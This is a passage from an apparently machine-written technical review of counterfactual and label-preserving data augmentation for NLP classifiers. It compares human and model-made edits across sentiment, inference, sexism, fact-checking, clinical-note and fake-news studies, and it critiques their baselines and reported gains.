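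The second task used SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, describes a scene, and the second is the hypothesis. Workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, so every original pair produced four edited ones. Three other workers checked each label. The training set had about 1,670 originals and 6,660 edits. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence, and the whole study cost $10,778.

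### What the edits changed

The table gives accuracy on the film reviews, in per cent, for a linear classifier that weighs individual words and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

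The linear classifier trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so after editing these words appeared equally often with both labels and lost their weight in the classifier.

Classifiers trained on edits have an advantage on the edited test set, because the same pool of workers wrote both sets of edits under the same instructions. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy, so the edits have a recognisable style. Texts from other sources are a fairer test. Replacing half of 3,400 original training reviews with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. The edits improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons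 across five types of classifier and these three sources.

For inference, Kaushik and colleagues reported BERT's accuracy on original and edited SNLI pairs only.

| Training pairs | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | Both edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
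| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

With the training set held at 8,300 examples, including edited examples lowered BERT's score on the original test by 4.3 points and raised its score on the edited tests by 11.7. On a mixture of original and edited pairs, training with edits would therefore give a higher score if more than about 27% of the pairs resembled the edited ones. BERT trained on 500,000 original examples still scored slightly lower on the edited tests than BERT trained on 8,300 examples that included edits.

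Nearly all of the gain came from pairs with edited premises, where accuracy rose by 20 points, compared with 3.5 for edited hypotheses. A well-known shortcut in SNLI explains this difference. The workers who wrote the original hypotheses chose different words for different labels, so a network that saw only the hypothesis could label 69% of the original pairs correctly. The same network scored 15% on pairs with an edited premise, below the 35% it would get by always choosing the most common label, because the edit changes the label but not the hypothesis. When trained only on edited pairs, the hypothesis-only network fell to chance on every test, so the edits had removed most of the cues it could use.

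### The comparison with ordinary new data

Adding 6,660 edits to 1,670 originals makes the training set five times as large, and adding that much of almost any correctly labelled data would help. To show that edits have a benefit beyond the extra data, an experiment has to compare them with the same number of ordinary new examples, preferably by testing on texts from another source. The film-review experiment passed this test. For inference, nobody had yet run the test on texts from outside SNLI.

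Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether edited examples help RoBERTa generalise. They trained it on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on those pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 pairs in total), and on five random samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. They then tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset whose premises come from ten varied sources. Training with the edits gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same amount of unedited data.

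Models trained on the edited and ordinary sets also performed about equally on most tests of particular skills, with the exception of negation. One negation test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negative word without changing the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the 1,700 originals plus the edits than after training on the originals alone, even though the edits made the training set much larger.

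Huang and colleagues suggest that edits help by adding variety of wording. They counted the different 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words) in each training set and found 21,500 in the originals, 42,500 in the originals with edits, and 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. An edited copy adds less new language than a fresh example because it repeats most of its original. Greater variety is consistent with the gain over the originals alone, but it can't be the full explanation. RoBERTa did about as well on MNLI when trained on the edited set as on the ordinary set, even though the edited set had about 30% fewer 4-grams. Either the edits made up for some of the missing variety or RoBERTa didn't need it.

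Edits might still be worthwhile if they were cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers edit yes/no questions about a passage, usually so that the answer changed. With the total fixed at 3,700 questions, RoBERTa did equally well on two of three tests whether it was trained on unrelated questions or on clusters of up to four versions of one question. When an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question, the same budget bought enough extra questions for the edited set to give better results. Their edited dataset cost 20 cents per question, and they estimated that writing a new question might cost 60 cents. At those prices, a budget for 1,500 new questions would buy roughly 3,000 questions in clusters of four.

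Editing may not save time on every task. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked annotators either to write hypotheses from scratch or to edit a sentence already in the text box. Both took three to four minutes per prompt. Editing weakened the links between single words and labels, especially between negation and contradiction, but models first trained on the edited data did no better on eight other language tasks. However, these annotators were composing new examples from a seed sentence, which is a less constrained task than changing a finished example to flip its label.

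### Why a flipped label can teach too little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a different explanation. For example, a premise about a lady whose two children are eating pizza entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", so that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A simple word-counting classifier trained on both versions gives weight only to "eating" and "drinking", since every other word has appeared once with each label. If the hypothesis instead says that *three* children are eating something, the classifier still predicts entailment. It ignores the number as if it were a spurious cue, although the number is part of the content that determines the label.

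They also study this effect in a mathematical model. Each text has four pieces of content, each a number that averages +0.5 under one label and −0.5 under the other, and a cue that averages +1 or −1. Each of the five has a variance of 1 around its average. An edit moves some of the content to the other label's average and leaves everything else unchanged. With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on equal numbers of originals and edits gives no weight to anything the edits leave unchanged. The table below shows the resulting accuracies in per cent. In the "uninformative" column, the cue averages zero under both labels.

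| Training data | Cue as in training | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Edits change all four pieces | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Edits change two pieces | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Edits change one piece | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

If the edits change only one piece of content, the classifier does worse than one trained on the originals when the cue is uninformative in the test data, but much better when the cue is reversed. Testing only with a reversed cue would therefore make these edits look successful. According to Joshi and He, edits must change about 77% of the content for the classifier to match one trained on the originals when the cue is uninformative, but their proof assumes that edited and unedited content are uncorrelated in the test data. The two are correlated because both depend on the label, and accounting for this lowers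 the threshold to one half, as in the table.

To test the idea on real edits, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as replacing a word, inserting words or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type and compared the results with those from training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. It lowered accuracy on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on changed negations from 69.3% to 55.0%, although the negation test had only 80 items. Training on replaced phrases, a broad type that overlaps with several others, transferred better and beat the ordinary data on three of the five other types.

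The harm was smaller when edits made up a small share of the training data. When 10% of 7,000 training pairs were edits, training with insertions worked as well as ordinary data on tests of negation and slightly better on tests of replaced words. Similarly, for the yes/no questions from Khashabi and colleagues, a training set of 9,427 questions that included 683 single-word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

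When Joshi and He included more types of edit in the training set while keeping it at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose. With all the types included, the edits beat ordinary data, but only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs kept adding new content, while the workers mostly repeated the kinds of edit they had already made. The results also depended on the pretrained model. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edits as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with edits (70.0% against 73.8%). RoBERTa may already learn from ordinary pairs much of what it could learn from the edits.

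The edits also explain the trouble with negation. Workers often created contradictions by adding a word such as "not". Contradiction was already the most common label among hypotheses with a negative word, and the edits increased its share, even though they weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut overall. On the test that appends "and false is not true", RoBERTa scored 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. On natural MNLI pairs that contain a negative word but no contradiction, it scored 55.7% and 63.3% respectively.

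### Tasks where edits won at equal size

Natural language inference may be an unfavourable case. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on three other tasks in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* They replaced part of the training data with human edits, keeping its size the same. Edits made up half of the training texts for sentiment and for hate speech, and a quarter for sexism. The scores are F1, averaged over the two labels.

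| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, with edits | Other source, originals | Other source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The edits lowered every score on texts from the training source and raised every score on texts from elsewhere, most of all for sexism. The better results on film reviews may be partly due to their length. Editors usually changed a long review in several places, so a single edit covered more of the content than changing one verb in an SNLI sentence does.

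Training on edited posts can also make a sexism classifier flag more harmless posts. Workers had turned sexist posts into harmless ones but not the reverse, and 79% of their edits involved a gender word. For example, one editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". Edits like this teach a classifier that gender words are a sign of sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested BERT on posts from another source that all contained gender words. Training with edits reduced the share of sexist posts it missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged from 16% to 37%. The wrongly flagged posts may include those by women describing sexism they have faced. For hate speech, mixing edits that changed identity words with edits that changed something else reduced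 these false alarms without lowering F1.

### What this means for rewriting that keeps the label

Later experiments on machine-made edits also compared training sets of equal size. *CORE* (2022) includes a baseline with the same number of extra ordinary examples, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports results that control for the amount of training data, and Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained every classifier in *People Make Better Edits* on the same amount of data. Paraphrases, summaries and neutral rewrites need the same comparison when they are added to the original texts. If adding 5,000 paraphrases to 5,000 training texts improves a classifier, the gain is evidence about shortcuts only if adding 5,000 new labelled texts would have improved it less. When rewrites replace the originals, as in SMF, the training set stays the same size.

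Rewriting can still be useful when it loses such a comparison, because new texts need labels, while a language model can rewrite existing ones cheaply. Khashabi and colleagues found that with a fixed set of 1,000 original questions, each additional edited version improved RoBERTa's accuracy. Rewriting may therefore help someone who can't get more labelled texts, even if the rewrites only make up for missing data.

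Variety also matters for rewriting that keeps the label, where it would mean changing more than one cue and using several instructions, and preferably several models. An edit that flips the label makes all the unedited text look irrelevant to the label, whether it is a cue or content. An edit that keeps the label makes only the changed text look irrelevant, so unedited content stays linked to the label, but so does every unedited cue. If one prompt and one model produce all the rewrites, they can also introduce recurring phrases. *CoBA* gives the lack of diversity in minimal edits as a reason for making larger changes.

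## Tests of machine-edited training data on other datasets

Editing texts by hand is slow, so hand-edited datasets have stayed small. A language model can edit tens of thousands of texts, and it can change more of each one. The method in *CoBA* flips the label, as the human editors did, but rebuilds the whole text to fit the new label.

### Larger edits that keep the suspected cues

CoBA first trains five classifiers on the original texts and finds the five words that most affect each one's prediction. It treats a word as deciding the label if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as a suspected spurious cue if only one or two do. The language model GPT-4o-mini then breaks the text into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "their burger", "feels" and "incredibly fresh". It changes the triples that contain label-deciding words so that they support another label, and keeps those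 that contain suspected cues. It also shuffles the remaining triples, drops a few and swaps gender words. It then writes a new text from the triples, and CoBA adds this text to the original training data.

The classifiers would all vote for a spurious cue that they all rely on, such as the news agency's name in Verma's corpus, and it would count as a deciding word. CoBA would then change the cue along with the label, so the two would remain correlated.

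CoBA can also leave too much of the original text unchanged. In one example, a reviewer complains that a film's timeline is wrong and that a character has no motive, then calls the film worth watching but not great. A human editor reversed nearly every complaint. CoBA's version keeps these two complaints, makes a few other remarks kinder and calls the film great. A classifier trained on many such texts may learn to ignore complaints about the plot. Joshi and He found a similar effect with minimal edits.

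The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on ordinary test texts and on the test texts that people edited for Kaushik and colleagues. AutoCAD is an earlier method in which a model fills in blanks in a text to flip its label.

| Training data | IMDB | IMDB, edited by people | SNLI | SNLI, edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 91.5 | 52.3 | 86.2 | 70.2 |
| With AutoCAD's edits | 92.8 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 75.6 |
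| With CoBA's edits | 95.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 75.8 |

CoBA's 35-point gain on edited film reviews rests on a doubtful baseline. The baseline BERT, trained on the large IMDB collection, scored only 52.3%. This is strangely low, because Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on edited reviews after training on just 1,700 original reviews. Compared with 82.2%, CoBA's gain would be about five points.

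Models trained on CoBA's larger edits scored higher than those trained on AutoCAD's small ones, by at most 1.1 points on the edited tests and by 2.1 to 2.6 points on the ordinary ones. The extra variety therefore seems to help mostly on texts like the training data, on which training with human edits had usually lowered accuracy.

Much of that in-distribution gain may have little to do with shortcuts. *CoBA* also reports a version that turns IMDB reviews into triples and rebuilds the reviews from them "without any modifications". BERT scored 94.9% with this version, compared with 91.5% on the originals alone and 95.4% with the full method. If the labels were also left unchanged, rewording accounts for 3.4 of the 3.9 points. Plain paraphrasing also produced part of the gain, though a smaller share. Averaged over four classifiers and four datasets, accuracy was 89.5% without augmentation, 91.6%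 with paraphrases and 93.4% with CoBA.

The test on new sources is hard to interpret. After training on IMDB, the AUROC rose from 63.2% to 83.2% on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and from 61.2% to 74.0% on Yelp. With paraphrases, it reached 83.0% and 71.6%. However, the table also includes a method for detecting unfamiliar texts, with scores from a benchmark where AUROC measures how well a model distinguishes texts from a new source from texts like its training data. If the other rows measure the same thing, they don't measure how well the classifier judges sentiment on the new source.

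The gender swaps had a clearer effect. After further pretraining on IMDB reviews, BERT rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 59.7% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias. Adding CoBA's texts lowered this to 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. But swapping gender words without shuffling the triples reduced accuracy on IMDB from 94.9% to 92.9%.

### Adding a contrast between versions

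*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes both the training texts and the way the classifier learns from them. It adds two altered copies of each original text. In the first, an unknown-word marker replaces a few words of types that seem not to matter for the label, such as articles and pronouns. For the second, GPT-4o-mini changes as few words as possible to flip the label.

The classifier learns to label texts as usual, but it also gets a penalty based on distances between its internal representations of the three versions:

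penalty = max(0, distance to the masked copy − distance to the flipped copy + margin)

This form of contrastive training applies no penalty once the flipped copy is at least the margin further from the original than the masked copy is. For film reviews, the penalty made up 90% of the training objective, and the choice of hidden words changed on every pass through the data.

To decide which words to hide, Bae and colleagues removed one part of speech at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Nouns, verbs and adjectives always mattered, so SALAD never hides them. This leaves many cues visible, including nouns such as "Spielberg", their example of a name that a classifier might associate with praise. SALAD can counter such cues only through its flipped copies, which pair the name with the opposite label.

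They trained RoBERTa-large on the 1,707 original film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues' experiment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | IMDB | IMDB, edited by people | Yelp | SST-2 | Food reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 94.1 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 95.2 | 73.0 |
| With random word edits | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
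| With paraphrases | 93.4 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 78.7 |
| With human label flips | 93.2 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| With CORE's label flips | 91.7 | 95.2 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 86.8 |
| SALAD | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 95.6 | 85.4 |

Averaged over the last four columns, SALAD raised accuracy by 6.5 points, random word edits by 4.8, paraphrases by 4.0 and human label flips by 3.3. Nearly all of these gains came from SST-2 and the tweets, which are short texts. A model trained only on whole reviews may handle single sentences badly, in which case almost any added variety would help.

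The methods' results differ more on sexism and natural language inference. The last column shows the average result on two parts of a deliberately hard subset of MNLI.

| Training data | Sexism, same source | Sexism, edited by people | Sexism, other source | SNLI | SNLI, edited by people | MNLI, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| With random word edits | 91.7 | 37.7 | 81.6 | 86.6 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
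| With paraphrases | 92.3 | 29.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| With human label flips | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| SALAD | 93.1 | 88.5 | 83.4 | 88.4 | 80.9 | 74.5 |

Paraphrasing sexist posts made RoBERTa rely more on gender words as a shortcut. Its accuracy on posts that people had edited to change the label fell from 49.2% to 29.2%, far below chance. In theory, paraphrases that keep the gender words don't change how those words correlate with the label, but seeing the correlation in more wordings may have taught the model to rely on it more consistently. Label flips removed most of the problem.

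On sexism data from another source, however, the same methods scored within five points of each other. Classifiers can therefore perform similarly on an ordinary new dataset even when they differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut. Testing on the edited posts reveals this difference, but it also gives an advantage to classifiers trained on texts edited to flip their labels, because those texts resemble the test posts.

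SALAD's combination of label-flipped texts and contrastive training worked better than either part alone, with average accuracy on other sources of 92.2% for sentiment and 74.5% for inference. When RoBERTa-large trained on GPT's flipped texts in the ordinary way, it averaged 89.6% for sentiment, slightly less than with random word edits. For inference it averaged 68.8%, nearly five points less than when it trained on the originals alone. On both tasks, an older contrastive method that masks words instead of flipping labels did slightly worse than training on the originals alone.

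These figures probably overstate SALAD's performance somewhat. Bae and colleagues chose to hide eight words per review because that setting did particularly well on out-of-distribution data, and they chose the penalty weight for each dataset by its results. They also tested transfer between SST-2, IMDB and food reviews with much larger training sets. There, SALAD raised average accuracy over six pairs of datasets from 89.6% to 91.6%. Random word edits lost most of their benefit once the classifier had enough real text, reaching only 89.9%.

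CORE (2022) retrieves related texts and has GPT-3 use them to write a version of the original with the opposite label. Its training data gave the best result on tweets but lowered accuracy on the hard MNLI subset to 62.8%. Label flips can vary in quality. In an example from Bae and colleagues, the original review describes a film as long and boring. CORE's version, which should be positive, begins "I don't know why I hate this movie so much". Bae and colleagues' own prompt produced "Short, exciting, delightful", which does flip the label.

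*CORE* and *NeuroCounterfactuals* control for the amount of training data, but the main comparisons for CoBA and SALAD do not test adding the same number of new, unedited texts instead, so they do not show whether collecting more labelled texts would have worked better.

### Replacing suspect texts without naming the cue

In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) replaced suspect texts with rewrites instead of adding to the training set. They did not flip labels or tell the language model which cue to remove.

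RAZOR looks for texts whose surface features differ most from those of texts with other labels. It gives each word a TF-IDF weight, which is high if the word is frequent in that text but rare in the collection. It multiplies the weight by a list of numbers that encodes the word's position, then averages the results over the text. A text's shortcut score is

1 − average cosine similarity to the texts with other labels

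The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A score near zero therefore means the text resembles the other class on these features, and a high score marks it for rewriting.

In RAZOR, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes several replacements for each marked text and checks in a separate session that the label still fits. RAZOR keeps the replacement with the lowest shortcut score, discards the original and repeats the process until the classes look as similar as possible. Unlike SMF, RAZOR does not change the test texts.

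The score depends on the weights of the words at each position, but not on which words they are. If "not" and "blue" had the same weight, swapping one for the other would leave the score unchanged. RAZOR can therefore detect a cue only if the cue changes the pattern of weights.

One of the tests used FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia that supports or refutes them. Many refuted claims are true statements that somebody negated, so "not" became a cue for "refuted". Deleting "not" would often make such a claim true again. RAZOR avoids this by asking for a new claim that the same evidence still refutes. These rewrites go beyond paraphrasing because they can change the claim's content as long as the label stays the same.

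The table gives accuracy in per cent. FEVER-Adversarial is a test set meant to contain none of FEVER's shortcuts.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | BERT with RAZOR | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | FEVER | 87.93 | 88.73 | 90.05 | 90.45 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Adversarial | 64.10 | 66.66 | 66.99 | 69.21 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 91.65 | 93.20 | 95.05 | 95.15 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 70.15 | 74.10 | 85.35 | 86.50 |
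| MNLI | MNLI | 86.70 | 88.50 | 90.85 | 91.15 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 83.05 | 84.75 | 90.30 | 91.45 |

RAZOR raised accuracy in every row, but the gains are small compared with the drop in accuracy between datasets. BERT scored 23.8 points lower on FEVER-Adversarial than on FEVER before the rewriting, and 22.1 points lower afterwards. The reported spread of these scores is one to two points, so a gain of 2.6 points is only weak evidence on its own. The largest gain, from SNLI to MNLI, is 3.95 points. Yang and colleagues describe it as 5.63 points, but that is the gain as a percentage of the starting score.

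If rewriting removes a shortcut, accuracy should rise more on new data than on data like the training set. When BERT was trained on SNLI, accuracy rose by 3.95 points on new data and 1.55 points on SNLI itself. When it was trained on MNLI, the gains were about the same on both datasets (1.70 points on SNLI and 1.80 on MNLI), so the rewriting may have improved the training data in some general way.

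Yang and colleagues also counted "no" and "not" in 500 pairs of original and rewritten claims and found 36.2% fewer in the rewrites, a smaller drop than the halving they report in their abstract. The count combines supported and refuted claims, but whether these words provide a shortcut depends on how they are divided between the two. GPT-3.5 might well use fewer negations than people asked to write false claims, even without RAZOR's score to guide it.

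One experiment tested whether the score matters by replacing it with one based on the classifier's own representations of the texts. That version did worse on the ordinary FEVER test, so the choice of texts seems to make some difference. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen rewrites would have been more informative, especially on FEVER-Adversarial.

CrossAug, an older method that adds negated claims and altered evidence, raised BERT's score on FEVER to 90.3%, which was better than RAZOR's result. But it lowered BERT's score on FEVER-Adversarial to 63.6%, and RAZOR did better there.

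### Notes by another doctor or nurse

Feder and colleagues focused on one cue, the writing style of whoever wrote a hospital note. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of more than two million notes by about 3,500 doctors, nurses and other staff at a hospital in Boston. They tested the classifiers on notes from elsewhere. All of them started from PubMed BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical abstracts.

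Feder and colleagues aimed to train a model on versions of each discharge summary in the styles of several writers. They used notes from earlier in the patient's stay to separate a writer's style from the illnesses that writer usually sees.

Suppose patients A and B had the same caregiver at first, with similar medicines and laboratory results, but different caregivers wrote their discharge summaries. The summary that B's second caregiver would have written for A is then roughly

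A's earlier note + (B's discharge summary − B's earlier note)

Economists call this approach difference in differences. It assumes that, after matching, the change from earlier note to summary would be the same for both patients. If B suddenly got worse, the difference would also reflect B's illness.

The calculation uses the lists of numbers with which a language model represents the notes, because one text cannot be subtracted from another. In the main clinical experiments, the classifier therefore learned from shifted representations, and no language model had to write new notes. The experiments are good evidence for changing the style associated with a label, but only indirect evidence for rewriting texts.

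In the first task, finding medical conditions in notes, the method raised precision (the share of detected conditions that are correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions that the classifier detects) by more than 8 on records from other institutions. It did not improve either measure on notes from the original hospital. The pattern was the same for dividing notes into sections without using headings.

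The third task was to find private details about patients that remained after names, dates and similar identifiers were removed. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Original hospital | Other hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| With extra notes from a language model, without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| With reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| With notes shifted to another caregiver | 79.7 | 71.9 |

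The untargeted notes worked best at the original hospital but slightly reduced performance elsewhere. Shifting the caregiver raised performance elsewhere by five points, about two more than reweighting did. All of this gain came from fewer false positives. Precision rose from 53.3% to 59.8%, while recall stayed at 90%.

Other hospitals also have different patients, equipment and rules for writing notes, so these tests can't show that caregiver style caused the original drop. The matching is still informative, because the untargeted notes didn't give the same benefit.

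Feder and colleagues used rewritten text in a smaller experiment with restaurant reviews. They selected reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the restaurant's rating, and had GPT-4 rewrite each review as a more talkative or less talkative customer might have written it. The examples that guided GPT-4 had similar ratings but differed in whether they mentioned the food. The rewrites raised a simple word-counting classifier's accuracy under the shifted correlation from 64% to 75%, compared with 68% for reweighting. On the unmodified collection, they lowered its accuracy from 85% to 84%.

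Rewriting reviews in the style of randomly chosen ones lowered the scores in both settings, to 62% and 80%. Matching reviews on rating but not on whether they mention food gave 70% under the shift. The food method produced 2,537 rewrites and the other two about 1,000 each, so part of its five-point lead over the second-best method may come from the extra text.

A sample note shows why rewriting medical text is risky. The original, which GPT-4 generated, describes a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of high blood pressure. The version rewritten in another doctor's style calls him middle-aged and omits the high blood pressure. If the classifier's task is to find every condition in a note, the rewrite has removed one that it should find.

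### What extra text does without a target

Random word edits and paraphrases did surprisingly well on film reviews even though they did not target any cue. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) suggests one reason. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained classifiers to assign patents for assistive technology to 64 overlapping categories, such as hearing aids and smart prosthetics. In the smallest setting, they had 165 real patents, with only two or three examples for most categories.

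To produce more text, six openly available language models either paraphrased the real patents or wrote new technical texts for a given set of categories, guided by three real examples. With the best set of new texts, the micro-averaged F1 score of a BERT model for patents rose from 0.120 to 0.702. This score counts every decision about every category equally.

Repeating the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the augmented one gave a score of 0.678. Repetition therefore accounts for 0.558 of the augmented set's gain, and new wording for only 0.024.

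Duplicating the training texts adds no information, but it gives the model more updates when the number of passes is fixed. With 165 patents in batches of 16, ten passes give about 110 updates, which is very few for learning 64 categories. The same effect may inflate the gains from paraphrases in other studies that fix the number of passes and start with a small dataset. A fair comparison needs either duplicated originals as a baseline or the same number of updates for each method.

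The more Yousefiramandi and Cooney relied on paraphrasing, the worse their results were, because all the paraphrases came from the same 165 documents. When they fixed the total number of texts, the best mixture was 20% to 30% real and the rest synthetic, and training only on synthetic texts did very badly. Methods that replace every original may also do badly, although the synthetic texts in this test were newly written rather than rewritten from originals.

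Synthetic text helped less as the number of real patents grew. With 165 real patents, the synthetic sets that differed most from real patents tended to help most, with a correlation of 0.95 between difference and benefit. The correlation was −0.73 with 1,409 real patents, so closer imitations tended to help more. The first result probably reflects the amount of synthetic text, because the models produced far more new texts than paraphrases.

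Text written for a known label can also create a shortcut by naming the label. Yousefiramandi and Cooney checked for this by masking the category names, leaving them out of the instructions, and testing only on the narrower categories. BERT kept at least 86% of its gain in these checks.

The test patents came from the same collection as the training patents, so the study doesn't test performance under distribution shift. Its duplicated baseline still helps in judging the film-review results. Random word edits added 4.8 points on other sources when RoBERTa was trained on 1,707 reviews, but only 0.3 points on the transfers with much larger training sets. This drop would be expected if the edits were making up for scarce data rather than reducing reliance on shortcuts, since adding data with the same spurious correlation doesn't remove that correlation.

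### Gains and costs side by side

The table shows changes in percentage points compared with training on the original data, rounded after subtraction. The measure is accuracy unless otherwise stated in the table. The CoBA and RAZOR figures are for BERT. An empty cell means there is no figure for that comparison.

| Study | Operation | Shift | Change out of distribution | Change in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
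| *CoBA* | Label flips through triples, added | IMDB to reviews edited by people | +34.9, from a doubtful baseline | +3.9 |
| *CoBA* | Label flips through triples, added | SNLI to pairs edited by people | +5.6 | +3.9 |
| Bae and colleagues | Label flips and masking, with contrastive training | IMDB to four other sources | +6.5 | −0.4 |
| Bae and colleagues | Label flips and masking, with contrastive training | Sexism, other source | +2.4 | +0.4 |
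| Bae and colleagues | Label flips and masking, with contrastive training | SNLI to hard MNLI | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Bae and colleagues | Paraphrases, added | IMDB to four other sources | +4.0 | −0.8 |
| Bae and colleagues | Paraphrases, added | Sexism, other source | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Bae and colleagues | Paraphrases, added | SNLI to hard MNLI | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rewrites with the same label, replacing | FEVER to FEVER-Adversarial | +2.6 | +0.8 |
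| Yang and colleagues | Rewrites with the same label, replacing | SNLI to MNLI | +4.0 | +1.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rewrites with the same label, replacing | MNLI to SNLI | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Feder and colleagues | Representations shifted to another caregiver, added | Conditions, other hospitals | Over +7 precision, over +8 recall | |
| Feder and colleagues | Representations shifted to another caregiver, added | Private details, other hospital data | +5.0 F1 | +0.4 F1 |
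| Feder and colleagues | Reviews with mention of food changed, added | Changed link between food and rating | +11 | −1 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | New texts for given labels, added | None | | +58.2 F1, or +2.4 over duplicated originals |

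## Tests on texts rewritten in another style or tone

Publishers and people who want a false story to pass as true can restyle an article before it reaches a fake news detector. In several experiments, researchers therefore trained detectors on ordinary news and tested them on articles that a language model had rewritten in another style. Each article keeps its label because the rewrite is supposed to preserve its claims.

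### Showing the detector several styles

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used three news collections, each half true and half false. PolitiFact has 450 articles, mostly on politics, GossipCop has 7,916 on celebrities, and LUN has 7,500, with a false half that mixes satire, hoaxes and propaganda. A fifth of each collection served as the test set. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the true test articles in the style of tabloids and the false ones in the style of mainstream news, which reversed the usual link between style and truth.

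RoBERTa, trained on the original articles, lost 11 points of F1 on PolitiFact, 3 on GossipCop and 30 on LUN. Language models not trained on these collections often lost more. GPT-3.5 fell from 69.6% to 42.1% on PolitiFact, and Llama 2 from 71.0% to 32.6% on LUN. These models must have learned to associate tabloid style with falsehood during their general training.

Wu and colleagues call their remedy SheepDog. For every training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a tone typical of reliable news, such as "neutral", and one in a tone typical of unreliable news, such as "sensational". RoBERTa then learns from the original and both versions by minimising the sum of three losses:

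total loss = news loss + style loss + attribution loss

The news loss is the usual penalty for mislabelling the original article. The style loss measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the detector's prediction for the original and its prediction for each rewritten version, then averages the two results. The divergence is zero when two predictions agree. If the detector rates an article 90% likely to be false and its calm version only 60%, the divergence from the first prediction to the second is about 0.23.

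The attribution loss trains a second output to judge four aspects of an article's content: whether it lacks credible sources, is false or misleading, gives a biased opinion, or conflicts with reputable sources. GPT-3.5 supplied the answers for false training articles. For true ones, all four answers are automatically "no", even if the article is biased, so these judgements largely repeat the label.

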